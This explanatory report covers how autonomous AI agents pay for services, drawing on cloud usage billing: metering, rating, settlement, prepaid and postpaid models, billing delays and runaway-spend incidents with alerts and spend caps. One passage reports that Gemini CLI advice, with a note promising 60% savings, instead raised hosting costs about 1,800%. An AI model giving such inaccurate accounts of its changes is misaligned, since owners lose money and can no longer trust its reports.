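# Payment and billing systems for autonomous AI agents, and the lessons of usage-based cloud billing

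## What has to happen before a machine's purchase is paid for?

Payment and billing systems for autonomous AI agents let software buy services that its owner pays for. An agent is software, usually built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions, including purchases, without a person approving each one. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for and whose money it spends. Software was spending money unattended long before AI agents existed. Companies that rent servers or AI models by the unit run up charges every second, and the provider later bills a stored card or sends an invoice. Since 2025, card networks, technology companies and cryptocurrency firms have also built ways for an agent to pay by itself. One is x402, a protocol that lets a web server require payment as part of an ordinary web request.

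In 2026 research with the data firm Artemis, Visa splits agents' purchases into two groups. The first resembles ordinary online shopping, such as an agent booking a flight for a person, and the amounts are what a consumer would spend anyway. The second, which strains payment systems more, consists of small, frequent payments between programs, usually well under a dollar, for a database query or a small amount of computing.

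A research agent that gathers material for a firm's analysts might make 20,000 paid requests a day to online services, at an average price of $0.002. That comes to $40 a day, or $1,200 in a 30-day month. The agent would make 600,000 purchases that month, or one every 4.3 seconds if they were spread evenly, so no person is going to approve them one at a time.

### One request, step by step

The agent asks a data seller for an article. The seller must first set a price, and the agent must be able to find it in a posted list or in a quote in the seller's reply. Suppose the seller charges $0.001 for a search and $0.006 for a full document. Then 16,000 searches and 4,000 documents make up the day's $40. The average is $0.002 per request, but no single request is priced at that amount.

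The next requirement is delegated authority, meaning what the owner has permitted the agent to buy. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which works on open standards for agents, says such a permission has to specify whether the owner approved this seller and this amount, whether the agent may buy now or should wait for a lower price, and when the approval expires. The seller also needs to know which agent is asking, and the payment company needs proof that the owner agreed. Existing law fits this awkwardly. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) points out that most payment regimes require each payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. Here the owner gives one instruction that leads to 600,000 purchases a month. The owner's consent then takes the form of a standing permission with limits, and each payment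 is legitimate only if it falls within them.

The seller delivers the article and records the delivery. This is metering, which means recording each unit of service used, such as a request, a second of computing or a thousand tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process). *Introduction to Accounting Management* (Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000), an early guide to charging for internet services, requires that usage be "measured, rated, assigned, and communicated", where assigning means attaching it to the right account. If the seller's system drops one record in a hundred, the seller goes unpaid for 200 requests a day, or $0.40, from this one customer. Duplicate records overcharge the customer instead. An agent that gets no answer may well ask again, and the seller then has to decide whether it has sold one article or two.

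Rating turns the metered quantities into charges by applying prices, discounts and free allowances. For a flat price this is one multiplication. It is harder when the price varies. Aboba and colleagues describe sessions that run from a peak period into an off-peak one, which require the meter to produce a separate record for each price. A monthly free allowance makes the charge for one request depend on how many came before it, so a seller with several data centres can't be sure of the charge until it has gathered all the records.

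Somebody must then approve or sign the payment. With a card, the seller's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve the charge. The card industry calls this approval authorization, a word also used for the owner's consent. A bank will often approve a purchase that the owner never permitted, because it checks the card and the account but cannot see the agent's instructions. With a stablecoin, a blockchain token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, the buyer's software signs the transfer with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and no issuing bank approves the payment.

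Money moves at settlement, the transfer that discharges what the buyer owes the seller, and not when the purchase is approved. CPMI's *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, the central banks' reference list, distinguishes settlement from final settlement, which it defines as "irrevocable and unconditional" and as a legally defined moment. Finality is the point after which the system that carried a settled payment cannot reverse it. A card payment can settle within days but stay reversible for much longer, because the cardholder may dispute it and the card network may take the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback.

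In practice, buyers and sellers can dispute only bundles of charges, such as a day's failed requests or a month's bill. If the article arrives empty, the seller can refund the $0.006, provided the agent notices and the seller agrees, but one minute of a person's time on the complaint would cost either side far more than the refund. According to Visa's research, the evidence rules for card disputes also developed around human purchases, which usually have one clear order to point to.

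*The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) explains that an American bank may have to refund a consumer for an unauthorised transfer even when the transfer is final and the bank has no right to get the money back through the payment system. This protection covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the research firm could not rely on it.

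### Paying after, before or at the moment of use

Recording use is the only step that has to happen at every request. The other steps can be spread out or grouped together, depending mostly on when the buyer pays. Postpaid service is paid for after use, while prepaid service draws on money the owner deposited in advance. The agent can also pay for each request as it makes it. The table is based on prepaid deposits of $100, each of which lasts the research agent two and a half days.

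| Step | Monthly bill (postpaid) | Prepaid balance | Payment with each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the price | Once per account, from a posted list | Once per account, from a posted list | Per request, or from a posted list |
| Establishing delegated authority | Once per account | Once per account | Once, with a check of the limits at each request |
| Recording the use | Per request | Per request | Per request |
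| Computing the charge | Any time before the bill goes out | Per request, or per reserved block | Per request, usually before delivery |
| Approving or signing | Once a month | Once per deposit | Per request |
| Settling | Once a month | Once per deposit | Per request |
| Refunds and disputes | A credit on the next bill, or a dispute over the month's charge | A credit to the balance | A separate payment back from the seller |
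| Payments in a month | 1 | 12 | 600,000 |

The same $1,200 of research thus produces one payment, a dozen payments, or more than half a million. The research agent cannot use cards for the half-million payments, because the fixed part of each card fee would be many times the $0.002 price.

Frequent payment lowers the seller's credit exposure, the value it has delivered but not yet been paid for. Under the monthly bill, exposure climbs by $40 a day and reaches $1,200 on the last day. If the seller then takes five days to collect and the agent keeps working, exposure reaches $1,400. Aboba and colleagues saw the same problem in internet telephony and roaming, where a fraudster could run up a large bill quickly, and warned that "financial exposure increases with processing delay." Their remedies were to send each usage record at once instead of in batches and, in some cases, to make access depend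 on the customer's ability to pay.

Prepaid mobile telephony made that second remedy routine. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), an internet standard for charging prepaid customers in real time, sets out four operations: check that credit is available, reserve some of it, deduct what the customer uses, and refund the rest of the reservation. For the research agent, the seller might reserve $1 from the balance, enough for 500 average requests or about 36 minutes of work. If the agent stops after 430 requests, the seller deducts $0.86 and releases $0.14. While the reservation lasts, the seller can serve requests without checking the central account each time. When the money runs out, the customer must not be able to run up further charges.

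Prepayment, however, moves the risk to the owner, who loses whatever remains of the $100 if the seller fails or disappears. Paying per request reduces the amount at risk to a fraction of a cent, but either the agent must still pay before delivery and risk getting nothing, or the seller must deliver first and risk never being paid.

### Who starts the transfer

In a pull payment, such as a card payment or direct debit, the seller starts the transfer, using permission that the buyer gave earlier. The buyer starts a push payment, such as an instant bank transfer or a stablecoin payment. A seller can still request a push payment. *Faster Payments 101*, a guide from the trade association RSPA, explains that the request appears in the payer's banking app, and the payer's bank sends the money only after the payer approves.

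Ordinary transfers over ACH, the American network that moves bank payments in batches, take one to three business days, according to Benton, and the sender's side can reverse some of them. Transfers over FedNow and RTP, the two American instant payment services, settle immediately at any hour and are irrevocable, although the Atlanta Fed's *how do you say irrevocable* (2023) notes that the sender can ask the receiving bank to return the money.

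Pull payments suit metered service because the amount need not be known when the buyer gives permission. The seller measures usage, applies its prices and then charges the total. The owner trusts the seller to calculate the bill correctly, and the permission can cover more than one card. For example, the customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, allows the company to charge any other valid payment method on the account if the default one fails.

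In a push payment, the buyer sends the money instead of letting the seller collect it, so no seller can take more than the buyer sends. But the agent has to know the price before it pays, and it has to hold, or be able to use, the credentials that release the money. A faulty agent can then send money to the wrong place, with no chargeback to reverse the payment. Davidovic and Tourpe see the main danger of agent payments as adaptive software making irreversible payments without proper controls. They propose letting the AI model choose what to buy and leaving approval and settlement to fixed rules that give the same answer every time.

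### Subscriptions, metered use and purchases that an agent chooses

Machines already make payments that require very different amounts of judgment. For a monthly subscription, the owner agrees to the seller, amount and date once, and software repeats the payment according to that fixed rule.

With metered use, the software's activity creates the charge. AWS's *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?* gives the example of a group of rented servers with a minimum of four, a normal size of six and a maximum of twelve. When traffic rises, the system launches more servers without anyone approving them, and when traffic falls, it shuts some down. AWS charges nothing for the scaling, but the customer pays for the servers and other resources in use.

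An agent may also choose what to buy and from whom. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes Visa's levels of agent involvement in purchases. At the lowest level, an agent recommends products. At the next, it makes payments that the user verifies. It then makes payments under preset rules, such as renewing a service when usage reaches a threshold. At the highest level, it runs the whole payment and deals with other agents. Cloud customers would recognise the threshold renewal, but the highest level is new.

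Metered cloud service is the closest large-scale precedent for that top rung. A broken subscription still charges the same sum once a month, but a broken program on a metered account can spend continuously, in amounts too small to notice individually, and the owner learns the total afterwards. The research agent can overspend in the same way. Cloud providers and their customers have also had about two decades to learn what goes wrong and who pays for it.

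The two cases differ in the relationship between buyer and seller. A cloud customer has one known seller, a posted price list and a contract. AWS's agreement provides for monthly billing, though AWS may bill sooner if it suspects fraud or non-payment, and requires at least 30 days' notice before the price of a service already in use goes up. It also makes the customer responsible for all activity under the account, authorised or not, except where AWS's own breach caused it. Both sides know these terms in advance, even if they may be hard on the customer. The customer can even calculate the most the twelve servers could cost in a month by multiplying the hourly price of one server by twelve and by the 720 hours in a month.

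Suppose instead that the research agent spreads its requests evenly over 200 sellers. Each seller receives 100 requests a day, worth $0.20 in total, or $6 a month. The agent may meet a seller for the first time at the moment of purchase, with no notice period for price rises and no agreed rule for stolen credentials. A seller that offered monthly billing on those terms would be extending credit to a stranger. Aboba and colleagues made a similar distinction between accounting inside one organisation and accounting across several, where the parties cannot be assumed to trust each other and each typically needs its own copy of every usage record. The agent's owner would therefore need to keep a log to check against 200 sets of charges.

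An agent also behaves less predictably than a scaling rule, which responds to the same traffic in the same way each time. Munday warns that an agent may phrase a request differently, try another route to its goal or retry a transaction unexpectedly. If it sends every request twice, the day's spending rises from $40 to $80, even though no single purchase looks odd.

An owner can recreate much of the cloud billing arrangement by having the agent buy everything through one intermediary that holds the account, publishes the prices and sends a single bill. If the agent buys from 200 sellers at $6 each, the intermediary then has to pay each of them.

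## How does a cloud provider turn machine activity into a bill?

An intermediary that sent the research agent's owner one monthly bill would need a system like those cloud providers already run. These systems record usage within seconds, compute the price over the following hours or days, and collect the money weeks later. Suppose Google Cloud sold the agent a $0.001 search on 3 March. Based on the timings in Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle*, the owner could usually see the cost by 4 March and would receive the invoice by about 7 April. If the contract allowed 30 days for payment, the money might not arrive until 7 May.

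### Recording each request once

After the seller's server delivers a document, it writes a usage event. The payments company Stripe runs a metering service for businesses that charge by usage. In Stripe's *Create a billing meter event*, an event consists of a name for what the seller is metering, the customer's ID, a quantity, a time and an identifier. The data seller charges $0.001 for a search and $0.006 for a document, so it can count both in units of $0.001, recording a quantity of 1 for a search and 6 for a document.

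The identifier lets Stripe detect repeated events. If the server sends an event and gets no answer, Stripe may or may not have recorded it, so the server sends it again with the same identifier, and Stripe rejects the copy if the first one arrived. If the seller leaves the identifier out, Stripe generates one, and a retry then looks like new usage. Stripe promises this check only for a rolling period of at least 24 hours, because it designed the check mainly for accidental retries moments apart, but it accepts events up to 35 days old. A seller that restored a backup and resent last week's events could therefore charge for them twice, which would cost the research agent's owner $40 for each day resent.

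AWS and Microsoft also bill customers on behalf of other software companies through online marketplaces, where they use the hour instead of a separate identifier to detect duplicate reports. Under the rules in AWS's *MeterUsage*, a seller can normally report each kind of usage once an hour. The seller can safely repeat an identical report, but AWS rejects a second report for the same hour with a different quantity. Microsoft has a similar rule and tells sellers to add up the hour's usage before sending it. AWS makes an exception for software on AgentCore Runtime, its hosting service for AI agents, where a seller can report the same kind of usage many times an hour as long as each report has its own token.

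These checks stop a seller from reporting the same delivery twice, but they don't stop an agent from being charged again when it repeats a request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not charge for failed requests. But according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, it does charge when the customer's program disconnects or times out during a request that was on track to succeed. An agent that then repeats the request pays for two answers and receives one. A seller could prevent this by letting the agent attach its own identifier to each request and returning the first answer if the agent sends the same identifier again.

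The seller loses revenue when usage events are lost. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for services that report usage, recommends holding records for no more than five seconds before sending them, so that a crash destroys few of them, and keeping the risk of loss to 0.01%. For the research agent, that would mean two unbilled requests a day, worth $0.004 on average.

### From 600,000 events to one invoice line

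Next, the billing system adds up the events for each customer and period. A Stripe customer does this by setting up a meter, which fixes how to combine the events (as a monthly sum, for instance), and attaching it to a price, as Stripe's *Create and configure a meter* explains. The research agent's month shrinks like this:

| Stage | Records | Units | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of usage events | 20,000 | 40,000 | $40 |
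| The same day in hourly totals | 24 | 40,000 | $40 |
| A 30-day month in hourly totals | 720 | 1,200,000 | $1,200 |
| The invoice line | 1 | 1,200,000 | $1,200 |

The owner would see a single line for 1,200,000 units of data requests at $0.001 each.

A seller with heavy traffic may add up some of the usage before sending it to the billing system. Stripe's *Record usage for billing with the API* describes a standard interface that accepts up to 1,000 events a second, or about 86 million a day, which is as many as 4,320 research agents would produce. Above that limit, a seller can combine several requests into one event or use a faster interface that accepts 10,000 events a second, and up to 200,000 by arrangement. If the seller combines requests, only its own system has a record of each one.

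Stripe accepts events before it has fully checked them. If it later finds that an event doesn't match a known customer, it sends the seller an error report. The seller then has to correct the event and send it again, or the usage goes unbilled.

After adding up usage, the provider applies prices to it, a step called rating. According to Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export*, each row of exported billing data covers usage within one hour and shows the quantity, the list price, the customer's own price after negotiated discounts, and any credits. Google Cloud also applies free allowances as credits. If the data seller did the same and gave away the first 100,000 units each month, the owner would see $1,200 in charges and a $100 credit, and the agent would use up the allowance halfway through the third day.

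Volume discounts, like free allowances, depend on the month's total, so the final price isn't known until that total is. In *Understand Cost Management data*, Microsoft tells customers of its Azure cloud service to expect changes to the current period's charges until the invoice closes. Rounding also has to wait until the charges are added up. Microsoft adds two charges of $0.004 and shows the total as $0.01, whereas rounding each charge first would give zero. At the data seller's prices, rounding each search to the nearest cent would make all 480,000 of the month's searches free.

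### Late records and corrections

Usage records can arrive late because a server was offline or a network link failed. AWS Marketplace rejects records sent six hours or more after the event, according to AWS's *BatchMeterUsage*. Microsoft's marketplace allows 24 hours, and Stripe allows 35 days. The six-hour limit spares customers old charges, but a data seller whose reporting failed for ten hours would lose roughly the first four hours of sales, or $6.67 from the research agent.

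Cloud providers finalize a bill some time after the usage occurs. Google Cloud may move late-reported usage to the next month's invoice, so a search run on 31 March can appear on the April bill. Microsoft usually closes a billing period within 72 hours of its end, but occasionally takes longer. AWS updates its cost report at least once a day and treats the figures as estimates until it issues the invoice. A line in the report is final once AWS has filled in its invoice number, although refunds and credits may still follow.

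When Google Cloud finds an error after sending an invoice, it leaves the wrong charge and adds new lines to correct it. Suppose the data seller counted the documents of 12 March twice and charged $48 for them instead of $24. Under Google Cloud's method, the seller would add two lines to a later invoice, −$48 to cancel the charge and $24 to replace it, both with the original usage date. Google Cloud also labels each adjustment with a reason, such as wrong usage, a wrong price, a missed service target or goodwill. The owner can trace every change, but has to check later invoices to find the corrected cost for March.

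### Who lends to whom

How a provider collects payment depends largely on how much it trusts the customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to AI models by the token, and between them they collect payment through monthly invoices, automatic card charges and prepaid credits. To compare these methods, suppose an agent spends $40 a day on model access under each one.

Monthly invoices are mostly for large customers. OpenAI sends them only to Enterprise customers, typically within two weeks of the end of the month, according to OpenAI's *API billing and invoice timing*. Anthropic's customers must arrange invoicing with its sales team. Google's invoiced customers pay by check or bank transfer, on terms set in their contracts. Providers extend the most credit when they bill by monthly invoice. If a Google customer has 30 days to pay, the $1,200 invoice falls due about 37 days after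 the month ends. By then the agent has used another $1,480 of service, bringing Google's credit exposure to $2,680.

According to Anthropic's *Understanding your Claude API invoices*, an invoice paid by bank transfer stays overdue if the transfer is even a few cents short, and a correct payment can take around five business days to register. Anthropic's billing system cannot charge less than $0.50, so it carries smaller amounts forward to the next invoice. The data seller would have to sell 500 searches to reach that minimum.

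Google Cloud also charges stored cards automatically, whenever the unpaid balance reaches a threshold and again on the first of the month. It gives $100 as an example of a new customer's threshold and raises the amount as the customer pays. At $100, the agent would trigger twelve charges a month, and Google would lend little more than $100 at a time. The charge can exceed the threshold if costs build up faster than Google processes them. OpenAI similarly charges some customers' cards at usage thresholds or monthly, depending on the payment method and country.

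New customers now mostly pay in advance. OpenAI puts new API accounts, which let software send requests to its models, on prepaid billing, and most organisations that use Anthropic's API also prepay. Google began requiring prepayment from some new users of its Gemini models in March 2026. According to Google's *Billing*, prepayment is now the default for new users, and Google is moving existing developer accounts to it. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* presented the change as protection against surprise charges at the end of the month. With prepayment, Google also avoids extending credit to developers it does not know.

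A customer who prepays is lending money to the provider on poor terms. Prepaid credits at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google normally expire after a year. Anthropic does not refund them. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* lists a few exceptions to its no-refund rule, including verified billing errors and confirmed unauthorised use. Google refunds the remaining balance when an eligible customer switches to postpaid billing, although according to one answer in its billing guide, customers cannot make that switch.

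Automatic top-up turns the prepaid balance back into a stored-card arrangement. OpenAI turns it on by default when a customer sets up an account. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the customer buys $50 of credits whenever the balance falls below $10. With those settings, the agent would trigger a purchase every 30 hours, or 24 a month, and Google would hold at most about $60 of the owner's money. The balance then no longer limits the agent's total spending unless the owner also sets a monthly limit on top-ups, which OpenAI and Google both offer.

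OpenAI and Google may still extend a little credit by serving requests for a short time after the prepaid money runs out, then deducting the negative balance from the next purchase. Google warns that its billing data can lag by about ten minutes, during which the agent would spend 28 cents.

| | Monthly invoice | Automatic card charge | Prepaid credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Enterprise customers | Some customers, at thresholds or monthly | New accounts, $5 minimum purchase |
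| Anthropic | By arrangement with sales | None listed | Most organisations |
| Google | Invoiced accounts | Postpaid accounts, at thresholds or monthly | New Gemini users by default, $10 minimum purchase |
| Main lender | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Most outstanding at $40 a day | About $2,680 | About $100 | About $60 |

The amounts in the last row use Google's terms: 30 days to pay, a $100 threshold, and top-ups of $50.

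### How long before a charge is visible

The earliest measurements of this delay date from 2014. In *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues rented 272 small servers from Amazon across 19 accounts and ran each one for almost exactly an hour. On average, the charge appeared in Amazon's web console 6 hours 23 minutes after launch, with a standard deviation of 4 hours 13 minutes, and in the downloadable report more than an hour after that. Google's charges took 2.2 days on average over 13 tests, and 9.1 days in the slowest. Rackspace, a smaller provider, averaged 21.5 hours.

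A further test suggested why Amazon's delay varied so much. The researchers ran 25 servers for ten hours each and found that the bills changed every six hours, so the delay was shorter for a server started just before an update. But the updates were also unpredictably incomplete. One account's first update included seven hours of use, while another's included only two, though both servers had started at about the same time. A customer could not tell from the console whether the total included all use so far.

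Those tests were small and the systems have since changed, but providers still document similar delays. AWS updates the figures in its budgeting tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart (AWS, 2026). Microsoft usually shows Azure costs within 8 to 24 hours. Google Cloud usually shows costs within a day but sometimes takes longer, and it may charge a card before the customer can see what the charge is for. Faults can make the delay much longer. *GCP Billing Delay* (2026), by the software company Harness, describes an incident in which Google reported a problem with billing exports on 14 January and resolved it on 18 January. The research agent would have spent $160 in those four days, and a faulty agent could have spent far more.

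The delay in reporting usage depends on what the data is for. Google usually deducts Gemini usage from a prepaid balance within minutes, while its graphs of total cost can take up to 24 hours to update. The quick deduction protects Google from providing service that nobody has paid for. A late graph doesn't directly cost Google anything, which may be one reason customers' reports have stayed slow. The difference suggests that a provider can meter usage quickly when its own money depends on it.

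### Checking a bill when the seller runs the meter

The owner can easily check the arithmetic on an invoice and compare the number of requests with the agent's own log. OpenAI returns token counts with its model responses, and its *Billing questions* points customers to monthly exports they can compare with the invoice. AWS's cost report breaks charges down by hour and by resource. These records help the owner find which program incurred the charges, but the provider still supplies the quantities.

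A quantity that arises inside the provider's systems is much harder to check. Jellinek and colleagues had to try many pairs of timestamps to find the interval that best predicted Amazon's hourly server charges. Even then, they advised stopping a server 13 seconds before the end of the hour to avoid being charged for a second hour. Amazon also billed them for 3.4% less network traffic than they had measured, and in some tests it counted less than a quarter of the disk operations they had counted. The disk gap shrank to under 1% when they read and wrote at random places on the disk. They concluded that Amazon was probably combining and caching operations, so that fewer reached the meter. An ordinary customer would have seen that the counts differed without knowing why.

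Some of the errors overcharged the customer. Jellinek and colleagues created a 100-gigabyte drive at Rackspace, deleted it, and found charges 36.3% higher than expected. The deletion could hang, leaving the drive unusable but still billed. They found this bug because they knew exactly how much storage they had used and for how long. A company with hundreds of drives in constant use would have had little reason to suspect it.

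Caching creates the same problem in billing for AI models. Google charges for input tokens, output tokens, cached tokens and how long it stores the cached tokens. It provides a tool for counting tokens, but the tool is its own and the caching happens inside its systems. An owner can notice a count that is badly wrong but would struggle to prove a small error.

A customer who buys through an intermediary may still depend on the seller's own measurement of usage. AWS Marketplace checks whether a seller's usage report is on time and whether it duplicates an earlier one, but it takes the quantity from the seller's software. The customer gets another set of records but no independent measurement. A provider's own records may also disagree with each other. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* explains that two of the company's cost displays can differ because of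 rounding and refresh times. When they do, the customer owes the amount on the invoice.

Jellinek and colleagues wanted providers to publish the start and stop times they bill from, their counts of network and disk use, and the time up to which the figures are valid. They also pointed to earlier research on using trusted computing to prove usage, so that customers need not trust the provider's count. Such proof matters most for servers and tokens, where customers cannot see what they are paying for.

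The research agent is in a better position, because it buys searches and documents at flat prices. It starts every request and receives every answer, so its log can contain everything that the seller should charge for. Suppose the log adds up to 1,200,000 units and the invoice shows a single total of 1,206,000, a difference of $6. The extra units could be 6,000 searches, 1,000 documents, late usage from the previous month, or requests that timed out, which the agent logged as failures and the seller as deliveries. To find out, the owner would need the seller's list of events, with identifiers that both sides had recorded. If the purchases were spread over 200 sellers, the same half-percent error would come to three cents per bill, and only an automatic comparison would be worth making.

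## Why do metered accounts overspend, and what stops them?

A metering error of half a percent would cost the research agent's owner $6 a month. A fault in the agent can cost as much in under five minutes. Suppose a bug makes the agent send every request 50 times, so that it spends $2,000 a day instead of $40. The money lost to faulty spending, or runaway loss, is roughly the spending rate multiplied by the stopping delay, which is how long the faulty spending lasts. The owner loses $2,000 if the delay is 24 hours and about $7 if it is five minutes.

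The delay in stopping overspending has several parts. The provider has to record the usage and calculate its cost, the total has to pass the owner's limit, and an alert has to reach someone who is awake and knows what to switch off. The owner can shorten some of these delays, but not the ones inside the provider's billing system.

### Five unexpected bills

In March 2020 the startup Milkie Way tested a web-scraping program on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs as many copies of a program as the work requires. *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, by the startup's founder, describes what happened. Each copy read one page and created new jobs for the links on it. The program had no rule for stopping, and links back to earlier pages made it repeat work. Cloud Run allowed up to 1,000 copies by default, and together they read Milkie Way's database on Google's Firebase service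 116 billion times. At $0.06 per 100,000 reads, the reads accounted for $69,600 of the bill, which was just under $72,000.

At its peak the program made about a billion reads a minute, which cost $600, enough to use up the founder's $7 budget in less than a second. The budget email arrived the next day, because Google's cost data ran about a day late. The billing page showed about $5,000 when the founder opened it and $15,000 five minutes later. The total kept climbing for two hours, probably because late records were still coming in. The company's card had a $100 limit, so the payment failed and Google suspended all of the company's projects. Google later forgave the whole bill. The founder estimated that limiting the program to two copies would have cut the cost of the test by a factor of 500, to about $144.

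A bill can also grow when the customer's own software works perfectly. In 2024 the engineer Maciej Pocwierz created an empty bucket, a named container for files, on Amazon's S3 storage service. According to Willison's *30th April 2024* (2024), a widely used piece of software happened to use the same name as a placeholder, and Pocwierz's bucket began to receive requests to store files. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports nearly 100 million requests in a single day. S3 refused them, but AWS still charged its usual $5 per million, or about $500 for the day. The whole bill came to over $1,300, according to Dunenfeld's *Avoid S3 Cost Overruns*. AWS refunded it as an exception and then changed the rule. Since August 2024, bucket owners pay nothing for refused requests from outside their own organisation, as AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error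 codes* (2024) explains.

The same year, the web host Netlify billed a customer $104,500 for a simple site on its free plan. In a message quoted in *Bye, bye, Netlify*, the customer attributed the bill to 190 terabytes of traffic in four days, which works out to $55 per 100 gigabytes, or about $1,090 an hour. The customer blamed an attack that flooded the site with requests. The free plan included a traffic allowance, but after the site exceeded it, Netlify kept the site online and kept charging. Netlify eventually cancelled the bill.

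More recent cases involve AI models, which cost far more per request than storage or web pages. Lúcio (2026), in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, reports that the website of his family's tyre shop in Brazil normally cost about $44 a month to run on Google Cloud. In 2021 he had created an API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer's program to a provider, so that the site could show Google Maps. Google had long advised that such keys were safe to publish in a web page. When he enabled Gemini on the same account in December 2025, anyone with the old key could then use Gemini at his expense, and he received no warning. On 10 June 2026 somebody used the key to make about 594,000 requests in two hours, at a cost of roughly $14,000.

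Google charged Lúcio's card four times in 31 minutes. The charges rose from 2,000 to 20,000 reais, which he attributes to the billing system raising his credit threshold after each payment. The next charge failed because the card had reached its limit. He disabled the service more than three hours after the attack ended, and the cost data took about ten hours to appear. When he last posted, Google had not resolved his refund request.

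In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, the developer zanbezi describes a similar misuse of a key. The account had a budget alert at €80 and an alert for unusual costs, but both came a few hours late. At the average rate of about €4,150 an hour, spending would have passed €80 in 70 seconds. By the time the developer reacted, the cost was around €28,000, and late records then raised it to more than €54,000. Google's support staff refused to reduce the charges, which they considered valid because they came from the developer's own project.

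| Case | Trigger | Spending rate | How long it ran | Bill | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkie Way, 2020 | Program loop | Up to $36,000 an hour | Within about a day | Just under $72,000 | Google |
| Empty bucket, 2024 | Misdirected requests | About $21 an hour | At least a day | Over $1,300 | AWS |
| Netlify customer, 2024 | Flood of traffic | About $1,090 an hour | Four days | $104,500 | Netlify |
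| Tyre shop, 2026 | Misused key | About $7,000 an hour | Two hours | About $14,000 | Undecided |
| zanbezi, 2026 | Misused key | About €4,150 an hour | 13 hours | Over €54,000 | The customer, after a refusal |

### Loops, outside traffic, stolen keys and forgotten resources

These causes differ in how fast they spend, and therefore in what can stop them. A loop can speed up as it runs, because each step may start several more. It keeps accelerating until it reaches a technical limit, such as the 1,000 copies in Milkie Way's test. The research agent's fault is a milder loop that spends at a steady rate.

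When traffic comes from outside, the account owner doesn't control how many requests arrive. They may come from attackers, real visitors or, as in Pocwierz's case, other people's badly configured software. The owner can limit what the system will serve, but on some meters even refused requests have cost money.

A thief who steals an API key has every reason to use it as fast as the account allows. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* covers a software business that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini until a thief ran up that bill in 48 hours. An attacker can also run up charges without stealing the key. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, put a small AI service online and forgot about it. An attacker found its public address and sent more than 60,000 requests,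 and the service added Davies's key to each one. His account had a $2,000 spending limit, but when his spending passed $1,000 during the attack, Google automatically moved him to a higher tier with a limit of at least $20,000.

Forgotten resources usually run up charges slowly over a long time. *Google Cloud Run cost me $4,676 in 6 weeks* describes the result of following advice from Gemini CLI, Google's AI tool for programmers, on how to keep hosting costs predictable. According to the note attached to the change, it would save 60%. Costs instead rose by about 1,800%, although the services sat mostly idle. The charges were only $111 a day, but they continued for six weeks, and the writer discovered them when a card payment for coffee failed.

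*The anatomy of cloud bill shock*, by the hosting company Cleura, attributes the difference to what the meter counts. Some prices apply to what a customer reserves, such as a server that costs the same whether busy or idle, and others to what the customer does, such as each request. Cleura says forgotten reservations cause most everyday surprises, while the famous bills come mainly from charges per use. Cleura sells mostly the first kind, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the five bills above fit it. Cleura also cites the software firm Flexera's estimate that 29% of spending on rented infrastructure and platforms in 2026 was wasted. Closing an account may not end the waste, and AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns customers who leave to deal with their resources in every region where they have any.

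A weekly look at the bill would catch a forgotten server. It would do nothing against a thief who spends $7,000 an hour.

### Alerts and anomaly detection

An alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount, but it doesn't shut anything down. AWS can also send one when it forecasts that spending will pass that amount. AWS updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours, and the faulty research agent could spend $667 to $1,000 between updates. AWS warns customers that costs may pass the threshold before it can notify them.

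The alert threshold adds another delay. If the owner sets a monthly threshold of $1,200 and the fault starts on the first morning of the month, the agent takes more than 14 hours to reach that threshold. A daily threshold of $60 leaves room for a busy day, and the faulty agent would pass it in 43 minutes. Gao and Suarez, in *How to prevent unexpected costs for startups while building with AWS*, recommend daily budgets for this reason, especially for weekends.

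Even a prompt alert may arrive when nobody is available to act on it. *URGENT* describes a Gemini customer who slept through an email at 02:59 about reaching 90% of a budget, another at 05:26 about reaching 100%, and a notice at 07:12 that Google had suspended the service. Even a quick response can come too late. TechRadar reports that one developer revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but charges had already reached $15,400.

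An owner can get an earlier warning by monitoring requests instead of spending. Milkie Way's founder found that Google's monitoring of technical activity raised alerts within three or four minutes, while the cost data took a day to arrive. For the research agent, the fault would trigger an alert set at 2,000 requests an hour, more than twice the normal 833, within about three minutes.

Anomaly detection compares spending with the account's own history, so the owner doesn't have to choose an amount in advance. Google Cloud made its general anomaly detection tool available to all customers in October 2025. According to its *Cloud Billing release notes*, it added a faster version for AI services on 24 July 2026 that uses near-real-time cost estimates. The faster version checks each day's spending by service and lists the three items on the price list that contributed most. Gao and Suarez advise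 tracking each service separately to reduce false alarms, and mention a customer who noticed a 50% rise in the cost of one AWS tool this way.

Anomaly detection has little history to compare a new agent against, and it will raise false alarms for an agent whose work is irregular. It also doesn't stop spending by itself. In zanbezi's case, it was as late as the ordinary budget alert.

### Spend caps

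A spend cap stops further billable use once spending reaches a limit. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes something close to this, an action that a customer attaches to a budget and that runs automatically or after a person approves it. The action can remove permissions from particular users or programs, restrict a whole account, or target chosen servers and databases. AWS's Cowsert explains that it can respond to forecast spending as well as actual spending.

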